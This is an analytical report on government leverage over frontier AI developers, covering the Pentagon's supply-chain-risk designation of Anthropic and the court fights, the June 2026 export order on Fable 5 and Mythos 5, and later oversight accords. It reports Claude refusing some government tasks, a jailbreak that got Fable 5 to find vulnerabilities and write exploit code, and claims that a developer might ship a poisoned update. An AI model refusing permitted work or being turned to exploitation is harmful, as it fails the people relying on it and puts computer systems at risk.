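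### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The AI Act lets the EU use access to its market as leverage. The European Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. For a company with $50 billion in worldwide annual revenue, $10 billion of it from Europe, the largest fine would be $1.5 billion, while losing the European market would cost it $10 billion in sales every year.

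Withdrawing a popular model would also hurt the European companies that use it, and developers can challenge the Commission's decisions in the EU's courts. Powers over defence production mostly remain with national governments, so the French state would have to use French law to commandeer a model from Mistral, the leading French developer.

Britain's National Security and Investment Act, in force since January 2022, lets ministers block the purchase of a company, attach conditions to it or reverse it. A buyer needs approval to acquire more than 25% of a company in any of 17 sensitive fields, including AI. In November 2022, ministers ordered the Chinese-owned company Nexperia to sell most of its stake in a Welsh chip factory. The power is most useful when a start-up badly needs a foreign buyer. It gives the government little control over an established company that is not for sale, and it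 did not exist when Google bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, in 2014.

Parliament can also create new powers quickly. On Saturday 12 April 2025 it passed a law in a single day that let ministers direct British Steel, whose Chinese owner was preparing to close the blast furnaces at Scunthorpe. No British court can strike down an act of Parliament the way the US Supreme Court struck down Truman's order to seize steel mills. A British AI company would have to assume that ministers with a reliable majority could obtain similar powers over it within days.

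### What makes a legal threat effective

A firm has to judge both how likely a threat is to take effect and how much it would hurt. In this illustration, the firm would lose 10 by accepting the government's terms. The chance in the third column accounts for the possibility that officials back down or a judge stops them.

| Threat | Loss if it takes effect | Chance that it takes effect | Expected loss |
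|---|---|---|---|
| Seizing the firm | 100 | 2% | 2 |
| Ordering it to retrain its model under a disputed law | 40 | 20% | 8 |
| Withholding a licence it needs | 15 | 80% | 12 |

Withholding a licence would do the least damage to a firm, but it is the only threat that would persuade one that cared solely about its expected loss. Officials can withhold a licence quickly and from a single firm, with little review and little loss to themselves. Seizure has almost none of these advantages. It would require new legislation and a huge payment, it would frighten the rest of the industry, and the firm would sue the same day.

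The speed of legal action matters especially in AI because models become outdated quickly. If a lawsuit over a model takes six months and rivals overtake the model after nine, the government wins at most three months of useful access. The firm is also under time pressure if it is about to raise money or release a product, as Anthropic was when the FTC demanded testimony.

A legal power that is too easy to use can make agreement harder. If officials can withhold another licence next month without consequences for themselves, the firm gains little lasting protection by giving in now. It may prefer to fight in public, where the government's reputation with other companies is at stake. A government that wants a lasting concession may therefore have to offer something the firm can enforce, such as a contract with fixed terms or a licence that officials cannot revoke without giving reasons to a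 judge.

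## Cutting a firm off from government work: Anthropic and the Pentagon

In March 2026 the US Department of War designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, meaning that it judged the firm's product a danger to national security. The department was already using Anthropic's model, Claude, for classified work, but Anthropic would not drop two conditions on how the military could use it. The dispute is the clearest test so far of what a government gains by excluding a frontier AI firm from government work. Two federal courts have disagreed about whether the government acted legally.

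### Two limits and an ultimatum

US intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024, according to the undisputed facts in Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Anthropic gave the military looser terms than it gave commercial customers. It allowed uses such as offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but never mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. These two limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do, so it had to trust the department to respect them.

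The relationship grew despite the limits. The department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after an 18-month review and, in July 2025, a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform, and officials asked for a new clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

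On 9 January 2026 Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered officials to put the clause in every AI contract. After that, an exception for Anthropic would have given other suppliers a reason to ask for one too. When he met Amodei on 24 February, he threatened to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act if the company did not accept the clause by 5 p.m. on 27 February.

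Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for departments that relied on it. About an hour later, Hegseth announced his ban on military contractors doing business with the company. He signed the formal designation on 3 March, and that week the department's chief information officer told staff to remove Claude from all its systems within 180 days.

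### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth used two supply-chain laws at once. Congress wrote both mainly to stop hostile actors from hiding malicious code or faulty parts in government computer systems. No administration had applied the supply-chain label to an American company before, according to Lin's first ruling in the case, reproduced in *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*.

| | The defence law (10 U.S.C. 3252) | The 2018 law (41 U.S.C. 4713) |
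|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | The secretary of war | The head of a federal agency |
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What the harm is | Sabotage or other subversion of a national security system | Sabotage, data theft or other manipulation of information technology |
| Warning to the supplier | None required | Required in advance, unless the need is urgent |
| Milder measures | The secretary must find that none is reasonably available | The agency head must find the same |
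| Where the supplier can sue | An ordinary federal trial court | Only the federal appeals court in Washington, within 60 days |

Anthropic had to sue twice because Congress lets challenges under the 2018 law go only to the Washington appeals court, known as the D.C. Circuit, without passing through a lower court first. Congress made no such rule for the defence law. On 9 March Anthropic filed one case in Washington and another in San Francisco, where Lin sits. The overlap helped the department, which could keep Claude out of its supply chain by winning either case.

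### Judge Lin's rulings

On 26 March Lin suspended the measures before her, including the president's order and Hegseth's ban on contractors. She noted that under these measures the National Endowment for the Arts could not have used Claude to design its website, and a company that ran its customer-service chatbot on Claude could not have worked for the military. Her injunction still let the department switch to another supplier by lawful means.

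Lin's final ruling, on 27 August, favoured Anthropic on almost every claim. She read the defence law as covering covert sabotage by an adversary, not a supplier that argues openly about contract terms. The government's whole case rested on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic, although the department's own rules assign the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence. Michael finished the memo one business day after Hegseth had announced the outcome, and Lin found no sign that the department had seriously considered milder measures.

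The government also changed its account of the danger. In a declaration on 17 March, Michael claimed that Anthropic might shut Claude off or alter it during a military operation. Anthropic gave evidence that it could not access a model once the department had installed it, and the government did not dispute this. Its lawyers argued instead that Anthropic might supply a secretly poisoned update.

Lin also found that the government had violated the Constitution in two ways, by denying Anthropic a chance to respond before acting and by retaliating against speech protected by the First Amendment. She pointed to Hegseth's attack on Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric" and to Michael's memo, which counted the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as part of the risk. The government conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic.

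### The D.C. Circuit's decision

The judges in Washington were more deferential from the start. On 8 April they refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage how the military obtains vital AI during an active conflict. The military could therefore keep Claude out of its contracts, while civilian agencies could still use it.

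The court ruled for the government on 25 September by two votes to one. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk. He gave three reasons:

- Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks.
- These restrictions had stopped government users from completing work more than once.
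- A dispute had arisen over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation, so the department could not be sure that Claude would do what it needed.

Katsas also found that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair opportunity to contest the exclusion.

The majority rejected the free-speech claim because officials acted only after Anthropic refused the clause. According to the opinion, as quoted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, and the department had still given it the 2025 agreement and tried to expand the relationship. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, holding that the 2018 law did not authorise the exclusion, so she did not reach the free-speech question.

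The two courts can both be right about the statutes. *Anthropic诉特朗普政府受挫* (杨) reports that the appeals court accepted that Anthropic had no bad motive but held that the 2018 law does not require one. That law covers anyone who might "otherwise manipulate" a product. If "manipulate" means "control", the law covers a developer that openly trains its model to refuse tasks. But the phrase follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", which suggests that Congress had hostile acts in mind. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's words point to a different kind of threat.

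On 13 October Anthropic asked all the court's active judges to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility, and that Hegseth had skipped the advance notice Congress required (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The petition was still pending on 20 November (Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026)). Morse expects the full court to take the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile the exclusion remains in force.

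Anthropic's point about unchecked power has serious implications for its competitors. Every leading developer trains its models to refuse some requests, and none can fully explain how its models work. If those facts alone justify exclusion, a secretary could probably exclude any of these developers. But the majority also relied on the dispute over the overseas operation, so a future court could limit the ruling to cases with a similar incident.

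### Was Claude a security risk?

The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, told the appeals court that the main issue was trust and warned of a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). A military that plans around a model needs to know the supplier will not add conditions later. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, makes a similar argument for the America First Policy Institute, which supports the administration. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier of critical AI keeping control over lawful military uses.

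Officials could cite two incidents. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Later, an Anthropic executive questioned a military contractor about Claude's use in an operation. Amodei told the department before the designation that Anthropic did not object to that use. Michael also claimed that Anthropic had wanted the military to call the company in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits. If Anthropic did propose this, officials had good reason to find it unworkable in combat.

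These incidents are evidence that Claude might openly refuse a task or that its maker might object to one. They are much weaker evidence of sabotage. The clause Hegseth demanded would not have prevented sabotage, because a company that wanted to poison its model could sign the clause and still do it. Government lawyers told Lin that this concern existed whatever the contract said, which makes it hard to explain why Anthropic could have avoided the designation by signing.

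The department and its cloud providers also tested each version of Claude on realistic tasks before approving it, and the installed version could not change by itself. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Rao called the technology a "fundamental black box" in May. Testing may well miss a hidden flaw in such a system, but that is also true of the rival models the department chose instead.

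Anthropic's simplest argument was that the department could have stopped buying Claude. Government lawyers replied that this would not have removed Claude from products supplied by other contractors. That is a real gap in Anthropic's argument, although Michael's memo did not mention it. Lin noted that ordinary procurement rules also restrict the use of subcontractors, and the department could probably also have banned Claude in its future contracts.

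The timing does little to settle whether the government was punishing speech. As the majority in Washington stressed, Anthropic had criticised government uses of AI for years without punishment. But, as Lin replied, it had also kept the same two contractual limits for two years without punishment. Its statement of 26 February was both a refusal to sign and a public criticism, so the government could have been responding to either when it acted a day later.

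The breadth of the response is better evidence of punishment, because stopping an arts agency from using Claude does not protect a weapons system. The D.C. Circuit did not have to justify that ban, because its case concerned only the department's own supply chain. A government can have a sound reason to avoid a supplier and still punish it unlawfully. *Lawfare* reached roughly this view at the start of the dispute, accepting that Claude raised some concerns about reliability but finding serious legal problems in a procurement power it described as rarely used.

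### What exclusion cost Anthropic

The Pentagon contract itself gave the government little leverage. It was worth at most $200 million over two years, or $100 million a year. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its annualised revenue had passed $30 billion, so losing the contract would have cost it about 0.3% of its revenue. The full set of measures was far more threatening. Anthropic estimated that they would cut its revenue from defence contractors and related customers by 50–100%, and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Even a $2 billion loss would be 20 times the contract's maximum annual value.

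Most of that threat did not survive in court:

| Measure | Who would have to stop using Claude | Legal position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The Pentagon stops buying Claude | The Pentagon | Lawful if it follows ordinary procurement rules |
| Designation under the 2018 law | The Pentagon, and contractors in their work for it | Upheld, with a petition for rehearing pending |
| Designation under the defence law | The Pentagon's national security systems, and their suppliers | Struck down |
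| The president's order | Every federal agency | Lin blocked agencies from carrying it out |
| Hegseth's ban on contractors | Any company that works for the military, even in unrelated business | Struck down |

The government's lawyers had already narrowed the designation under the defence law. According to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, they told Lin that contractors could keep using Claude for commercial work and for other agencies. They said contractors could also use it under a general licence to write software for a military system, unless the department separately told them not to. These assurances helped the government argue that it had acted moderately, but they also showed contractors that they had less to fear.

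The announcement hurt Anthropic's business before any judge intervened. More than a hundred business customers asked Anthropic what the measures meant for them. One partner with a multimillion-dollar contract replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration, although that work was unrelated to defence. The Treasury, the State Department and several other agencies dropped Claude within days. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, removed Anthropic from its main purchasing programme, according to Venable's *Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* (2026).

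Anthropic's sales nevertheless grew quickly from an annualised revenue of about $9 billion at the end of 2025. The government cited this growth as proof that the label had done no harm. Lin gave the growth little weight because her injunction had protected the company since March, and she was right that it cannot show what the full ban would have done. But the designation under the 2018 law stayed in force throughout, so the growth suggests that Anthropic can prosper without the Pentagon.

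It is less clear how much existing government business Anthropic lost. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse reports that the department cancelled its contracts with the company, but government lawyers told Lin that Anthropic's federal contracts had not yet ended.

A refusal can also win customers. Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store in the days after the ban. Anthropic had built its reputation on safety, so it might have lost staff and customers if it had given up the two limits under pressure. The government could not have prevented such losses by offering a larger contract.

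### What replacing Claude cost the Pentagon

The department would have found it difficult to stop using Claude overnight. Trump's order gave it six months, and Hegseth required Anthropic to keep supplying Claude in the meantime. Anthropic's lawyers pointed out the contradiction in calling a product an urgent danger while insisting on using it during a war. The department also now depended on the cooperation of a company it had just called an adversary. Trump threatened civil and criminal consequences if Anthropic did not help.

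To switch to another model, staff have to test the replacement on the tasks they need it for, get security approval and rebuild the software that connects it to their data. Some of this work also falls to contractors. Trade associations told Lin that their members had terminated contracts, frozen partnerships and faced re-engineering products they sold to the government.

By June the department had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows to new models. If it started when it ordered Claude's removal and kept the same pace, it would have finished in four to six months, within the 180 days. The last third may have taken longer, since organisations tend to leave their most difficult systems until the end. The number of workflows moved also doesn't show whether the new models did the work as well as Claude.

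The department could move this quickly because it had prepared alternatives. Google, OpenAI and xAI had all received agreements like Anthropic's in 2025. A new supplier that needed a Top Secret facility clearance might have waited 18 months for that alone, if its review took as long as Anthropic's. How hard it is to replace a model therefore depends heavily on whether a government already has a second supplier when a dispute begins.

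Amodei's offer to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier made Anthropic easier to replace, which weakened its bargaining position. But the offer strengthened the company's legal position, because the government could not claim that it needed an extraordinary power to remove a supplier that was willing to leave.

### How rival suppliers weakened Anthropic's position

At the meeting on 24 February, Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns. In its agreement with the Pentagon, OpenAI accepted the "all lawful purposes" wording and relied on existing law and its own technical safeguards to prevent the uses that Anthropic had refused. In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei called these safeguards "safety theater". Whether or not he was right, OpenAI had shown that the department could get an advanced model without conceding Hegseth's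 principle that it should be free to use the model for all lawful purposes.

Suppose Claude with its two limits is worth 100 to the Pentagon. The best rival model is worth 80 if its developer insists on the same limits, and 90 if the developer accepts all lawful uses. The table shows what the Pentagon loses by switching, and what happens if Anthropic then releases a model worth 130.

| Value of Claude with its limits | Loss if rivals insist on the same limits | Loss if a rival accepts all lawful uses |
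|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 10 |
| 130 | 50 | 40 |

OpenAI's terms halve the Pentagon's loss in the first row. They make much less difference in the second row, because most of the loss there comes from giving up a better model. A firm that wants a government to accept conditions on its product can therefore either stay well ahead of its competitors or hope that they insist on the same conditions.

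Competitors cannot easily coordinate a refusal. If Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had agreed to refuse the clause, they might have faced an antitrust case. Once one firm had refused, the others also had a commercial reason to accept. Employees at Google and OpenAI tried to make up for the lack of coordination with their open letter, and some later filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the Washington case, but they could not commit their employers to refusing.

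The wider industry supported Anthropic in court. In the Washington case, outsiders filed 15 briefs for the company and one for the government. Anthropic's supporters included technology trade associations, former judges and retired military officers. Many of those associations' members sell to the government and could face the same treatment. They could defend a supplier's right to refuse a contract term without promising to refuse it themselves, so their support did not reduce the Pentagon's choice of models.

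### The Pentagon's continued interest in Claude

On the morning of 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote "I think we are very close here." Two days earlier, in his memo, he had called the company an unacceptable threat to national security. By April, the White House and several agencies were also discussing Anthropic's newer model, Mythos, with the company.

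This interest weakened the government's case in California. Lin concluded that officials who truly expected sabotage would not have kept trying to buy from Anthropic, and she treated the email as further evidence that their stated reason was a pretext. The government's lawyers argued that if it had wanted to punish Anthropic's speech, it would not have continued negotiating after the company went public. Lin answered that officials could have intended to punish the company in public and then make a quiet deal.

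That would also make sense as a bargaining tactic. A buyer that wants better terms may threaten the seller and keep talking, and the threat is most useful while a deal is still possible. But the buyer has to claim that it can manage without the product, and Hegseth undercut that claim when he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and threatened to commandeer it. Anthropic could reasonably infer that the government would return if the company's next model was good enough.

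Disagreement within the administration gave the company another reason to wait. In early September the commerce secretary announced that Anthropic had resolved its differences with the government, but the Pentagon replied that it still considered the company a supply-chain risk, as 杨 also reported. By then the 180-day deadline for removing Claude had passed, and neither side had given up its position on the two limits.

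## Restricting who may use a model: the June 2026 export order and what followed

Anthropic's sales kept growing after it lost military work, because nearly all its revenue came from other customers. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used a power that affected those customers too, barring foreigners from using Anthropic's two newest models without a licence. The company responded by shutting both models off for everyone. Commerce withdrew the order 18 days later, after Anthropic tightened a safeguard and promised to cooperate more closely with the government.

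### How an is-informed letter works

The Commerce Department usually restricts exports by publishing a rule that applies to every company. It can also send an is-informed letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for specified exports. The requirement takes effect when the letter arrives. Commerce does not have to accuse the company of anything or publish the letter, and it also decides whether to grant the licence.

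Commerce regularly sends these letters to companies that make chips or chipmaking equipment, usually about particular buyers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. A public rule often follows. In August 2022, for example, Commerce told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell its most advanced chips to China, and in October it published restrictions covering the whole industry.

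A letter lets officials act before they have worked out a general rule. It also lets them treat two similar companies differently without explaining why.

### The order of 12 June and the shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 was available to the public and had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners who defend computer systems.

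Three days later, at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. It required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's foreign employees, could use either model, whether in Canada or in California. The letter threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for disobedience, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

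The order did not require Anthropic to cut off Americans, but it took effect at once, and the company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. Many people also use models through other companies' software, and Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that a sales tool or coding program can automatically pass a foreign employee's request to a restricted model. Anthropic therefore disabled both models worldwide and left its older ones running. With a few weeks' notice from Commerce, it might have been able to keep serving at least some American customers.

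The two sides then negotiated almost daily. On 26 June Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The exemption covered more than 100 companies and institutions, according to *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026). *US clears Anthropic to bring back Mythos 5* (The State of AI) reports that Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time and to require licences again. His letter did not mention Fable 5, the model that most customers used. He withdrew the whole licence requirement on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

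### What Anthropic gave to get the order lifted

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's main investors and suppliers. They had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic responded by training a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. When the classifier blocks a request, an older model answers instead. It also blocks more harmless coding requests than before, so Anthropic's paying customers bore part of the burden of the settlement.

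Anthropic also made four promises to the government:

- It will give officials early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, and assign staff to help with the tests.
- It will tell them quickly about serious jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) and patterns of misuse.
- It will set up teams for joint research and provide a significant amount of computing power for government testing.
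- It will work toward a shared, voluntary security standard for the industry.

These concessions are smaller than they look, because Anthropic had already been testing models with the government for nearly two years. The offer of computing power is probably the most expensive new item, because capacity is scarce. In return, Anthropic regained its two best models while it was preparing to sell shares to the public. It got no published assurance that Commerce would not send another letter.

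Anthropic sued within a week of the Pentagon's designation, but it negotiated over the export order. The difference makes sense given how much Anthropic lost each day the order stood. In the Pentagon case, 17 days passed between Anthropic's complaint and Judge Lin's injunction, so even a successful lawsuit over the export order might not have restored the models any sooner than the talks did. A lawsuit would also have pitted Anthropic in court against the officials who could lift the order immediately.

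### Whether using a model counts as an export

The letter rested on two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation that lets Commerce require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will be diverted to military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia.

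The main objection is that Anthropic had not exported anything in the usual sense. When someone in Toronto uses Fable 5, they send a question to a data centre and get text back, while the weights stay where they are. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce said that letting a foreigner use software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Companies have relied on those opinions ever since, and the opinions were still on the department's website when the order arrived. Congress is also considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give Commerce authority over remote access. Members would have little reason to propose it if the department already had that authority.

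It was also unclear what Commerce was controlling. The June order covered the models themselves, whereas a 2025 Biden administration rule, which Trump's officials chose not to enforce, had covered model weights. Export law defines "technology" as information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, and the letter did not identify that item. Commerce might have had a stronger case if it had argued that working exploit code was controlled information. That argument would support limits on some of Fable 5's answers, but would hardly justify barring foreigners from using it for unrelated tasks such as drafting emails.

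The military-intelligence rule has a different problem, because it names particular countries while the order covered every foreigner, including citizens of close allies. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials a factual basis for worrying about foreign spies, but finds no precedent for a worldwide restriction on that ground. The best reply is probably that a narrower order would have been easy to evade, since a Chinese intelligence officer could open an account from Singapore and Anthropic could not check who its users were.

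### A lawsuit that ended without a ruling

One customer, Legion LegalTech, took these objections to court. Legion, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5. It sued in Washington on 23 June, arguing that the order exceeded the department's powers and asking the judge to cancel it. Legion dropped the case after the model became available again. Its lawyer Diana Shutzer, quoted in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), said every company that builds on American AI still faced the threat of arbitrary disruption.

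No judge has decided whether Commerce can treat access to a model as an export. That uncertainty favours the government, because an order of doubtful legality still takes effect the same day, and the firm it hurts has good reason to settle before a court can rule. A ruling against Commerce would protect every developer, but the company that brought the case would bear most of the lost sales and damage to relations with the government.

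### Was it about security or about Anthropic?

Officials had good reason for concern. Anthropic had held back an earlier version of Mythos because of its hacking abilities, and it describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5, which was available to hundreds of millions of people, differed from Mythos 5 only in its safeguards. If the bypass had unlocked all the underlying model's capabilities, waiting even a week might have been reckless. The cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus blamed Anthropic's publicity, writing that some government will eventually believe a company that describes its product as a munition in every press release (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

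However, the bypass turned out to be narrow. Anthropic found that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could write the same exploit, even its own small Haiku 4.5. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but anyone with the report and access to the models could repeat them. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it.

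A nationality rule was also a poor way to deal with a jailbreak, because an American criminal could have used the same technique. Commerce may have chosen that rule because export law gives it authority over what foreigners can get.

PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos* reports that more than 120 cybersecurity and technology professionals asked the government to lift the order, which was meant to protect the field many of them work in.

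Some observers saw the order as further punishment for Anthropic's refusal to accept the Pentagon's terms. The Commerce Department had not restricted GPT-5.5, although that model had the capability that caused the alarm, and officials such as Emil Michael had publicly attacked Anthropic. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser on AI, wrote that he could not tell whether the order was "lawfare" against one company or extreme hawkishness on national security.

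The way the order ended fits the security explanation better. Officials met Anthropic's engineers almost every day, asked for a technical fix and lifted the restriction within three weeks of imposing it, whereas the Pentagon's designation was still in force in December. But hostility toward Anthropic may have made officials quicker to issue an order. They might have phoned a company they trusted more and given it a few days to fix the problem first.

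### Voluntary access, with an order in reserve

On 2 June, ten days before the letter, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary system for reviewing new models. Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the head of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models have hacking abilities advanced enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and the two sides can choose those partners together.

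The drafting seems to have gone fairly well for developers. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that earlier versions had asked for 90 days. The final text states that nothing in the relevant section authorises compulsory licences for new models, and it creates no rights that a company could enforce against the government. The protection against licensing was weaker than it sounded, because the June letter relied on export law, not the executive order.

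The government still gains information it would otherwise lack. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the system will have gaps if major developers stay out, and that those that join may face probing questions about how they build and test their models. Google, Microsoft and xAI had already agreed in May to let the Commerce Department's testing centre examine their models before release.

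On 26 June, the day Lutnick partly exempted Mythos 5, OpenAI showed how the voluntary system could work. It had previewed its new model, GPT-5.6, to officials, and at their request it first released the model to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI called this a short-term step while it helped design a repeatable process for future releases.

Nobody ordered OpenAI to wait, but it had just seen what happened to a competitor. Suppose a new model would earn a firm $20 million a day, and the government asks the firm to delay release by 14 days. If it never recovers those sales, waiting costs $280 million. If it releases the model anyway and officials respond with an 18-day shutdown, it loses $360 million in sales and perhaps another $500 million from customers who leave for good, for a total of $860 million. The firm should agree to wait if it thinks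 the chance of a shutdown is higher than about one in three. One export order can therefore make firms more likely to agree to later requests, even if they never receive an order themselves.

The same unpredictability also hurts the government. The Office of Senator Gillibrand's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), signed by five Democratic senators in August, warned that developers might delay releases and that foreign customers might turn to Chinese models. Austria had already suggested that Anthropic move to Europe. The senators noted that a blacklisted Chinese developer's share price roughly doubled after the June order, which shows what investors expected but not whether customers switched.

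They also asked what legal authority officials relied on when they told a company to change a model and mentioned export controls as the alternative. The question matters because an informal request leaves nothing for a court to review. In September a coalition of advocacy groups complained that the new review framework was confidential and asked Trump to publish it (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

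### The White House accord and its deadlines

The Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September shifted the bargaining from access to oversight. Its six signatories promised internal safety controls, outside audits and board supervision. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

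The accord originally had no deadlines, but the companies agreed to some on 3 December at a meeting with the White House task force on AI, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies will also "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then.

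A company could easily meet these deadlines without becoming much safer. There is no deadline for finishing an audit, so a company can hire an auditor on 31 December and give it little to examine. The standards are internal, so two companies could comply while holding their models to different tests. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a giant loophole in the provisions on auditors and asks who will audit the auditors. Her company sells AI audits and would gain from stricter requirements, but her question still needs an answer, because a company that chooses and pays its auditor can choose a lenient one.

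| Commitment | What the firms gave | What the government gave | Can anyone enforce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's promises of 30 June | A stricter classifier, early access, information and computing power | An end to the licence requirement | Probably not in court, but Commerce could send a new letter |
| Executive Order 14409 | Up to 30 days' early access, if they choose to take part | Confidentiality, and a say in choosing trusted partners | No, on either side |
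| OpenAI's staged release | A limited first release of GPT-5.6 | No published promise | No, though an export order was a possible alternative |
| The September accord | Safety teams, auditors, controls and board reviews | Restraint on regulation, which it can end at any time | Not directly, because the pledges are voluntary |

The accord may have more force than the last row suggests. If a company falsely tells the public that an independent auditor checks its models, the FTC could treat the claim as deceptive. The FTC's chair and the Pentagon's Emil Michael are vice chairs of the task force that negotiated the deadlines, so a company that misses a deadline will have to explain itself to officials who can hurt it in other ways.

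The companies have no comparable leverage over the government. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering making the framework binding, and a new president could abandon it. The companies' main protection is the government's wish to keep them cooperating, since an auditor or safety team will learn much more inside a willing company.

### Firms that ask for a power to block models

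Anthropic objected to the June order but not to governments having the power to stop a release. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, argued that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent process set out in law. Other companies also came to prefer formal rules. According to Constantin's *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (2026), by late June executives who had supported Trump's deregulation were calling his case-by-case approach worse than anything Biden had proposed.

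Anthropic gave more detail in a letter to Governor Gavin Newsom of California on 15 October (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky*). Independent evaluators would report dangers to the state's attorney general, who could ask a court to pause a model's release, its use inside the company or further work on it if they saw a near-term risk of catastrophe. Safety auditors would work inside the leading companies, which would pay into a state-run fund instead of paying the auditors themselves. That would address one of the accord's main weaknesses. Anthropic has also circulated a draft federal bill that would give the Commerce Department a similar role.

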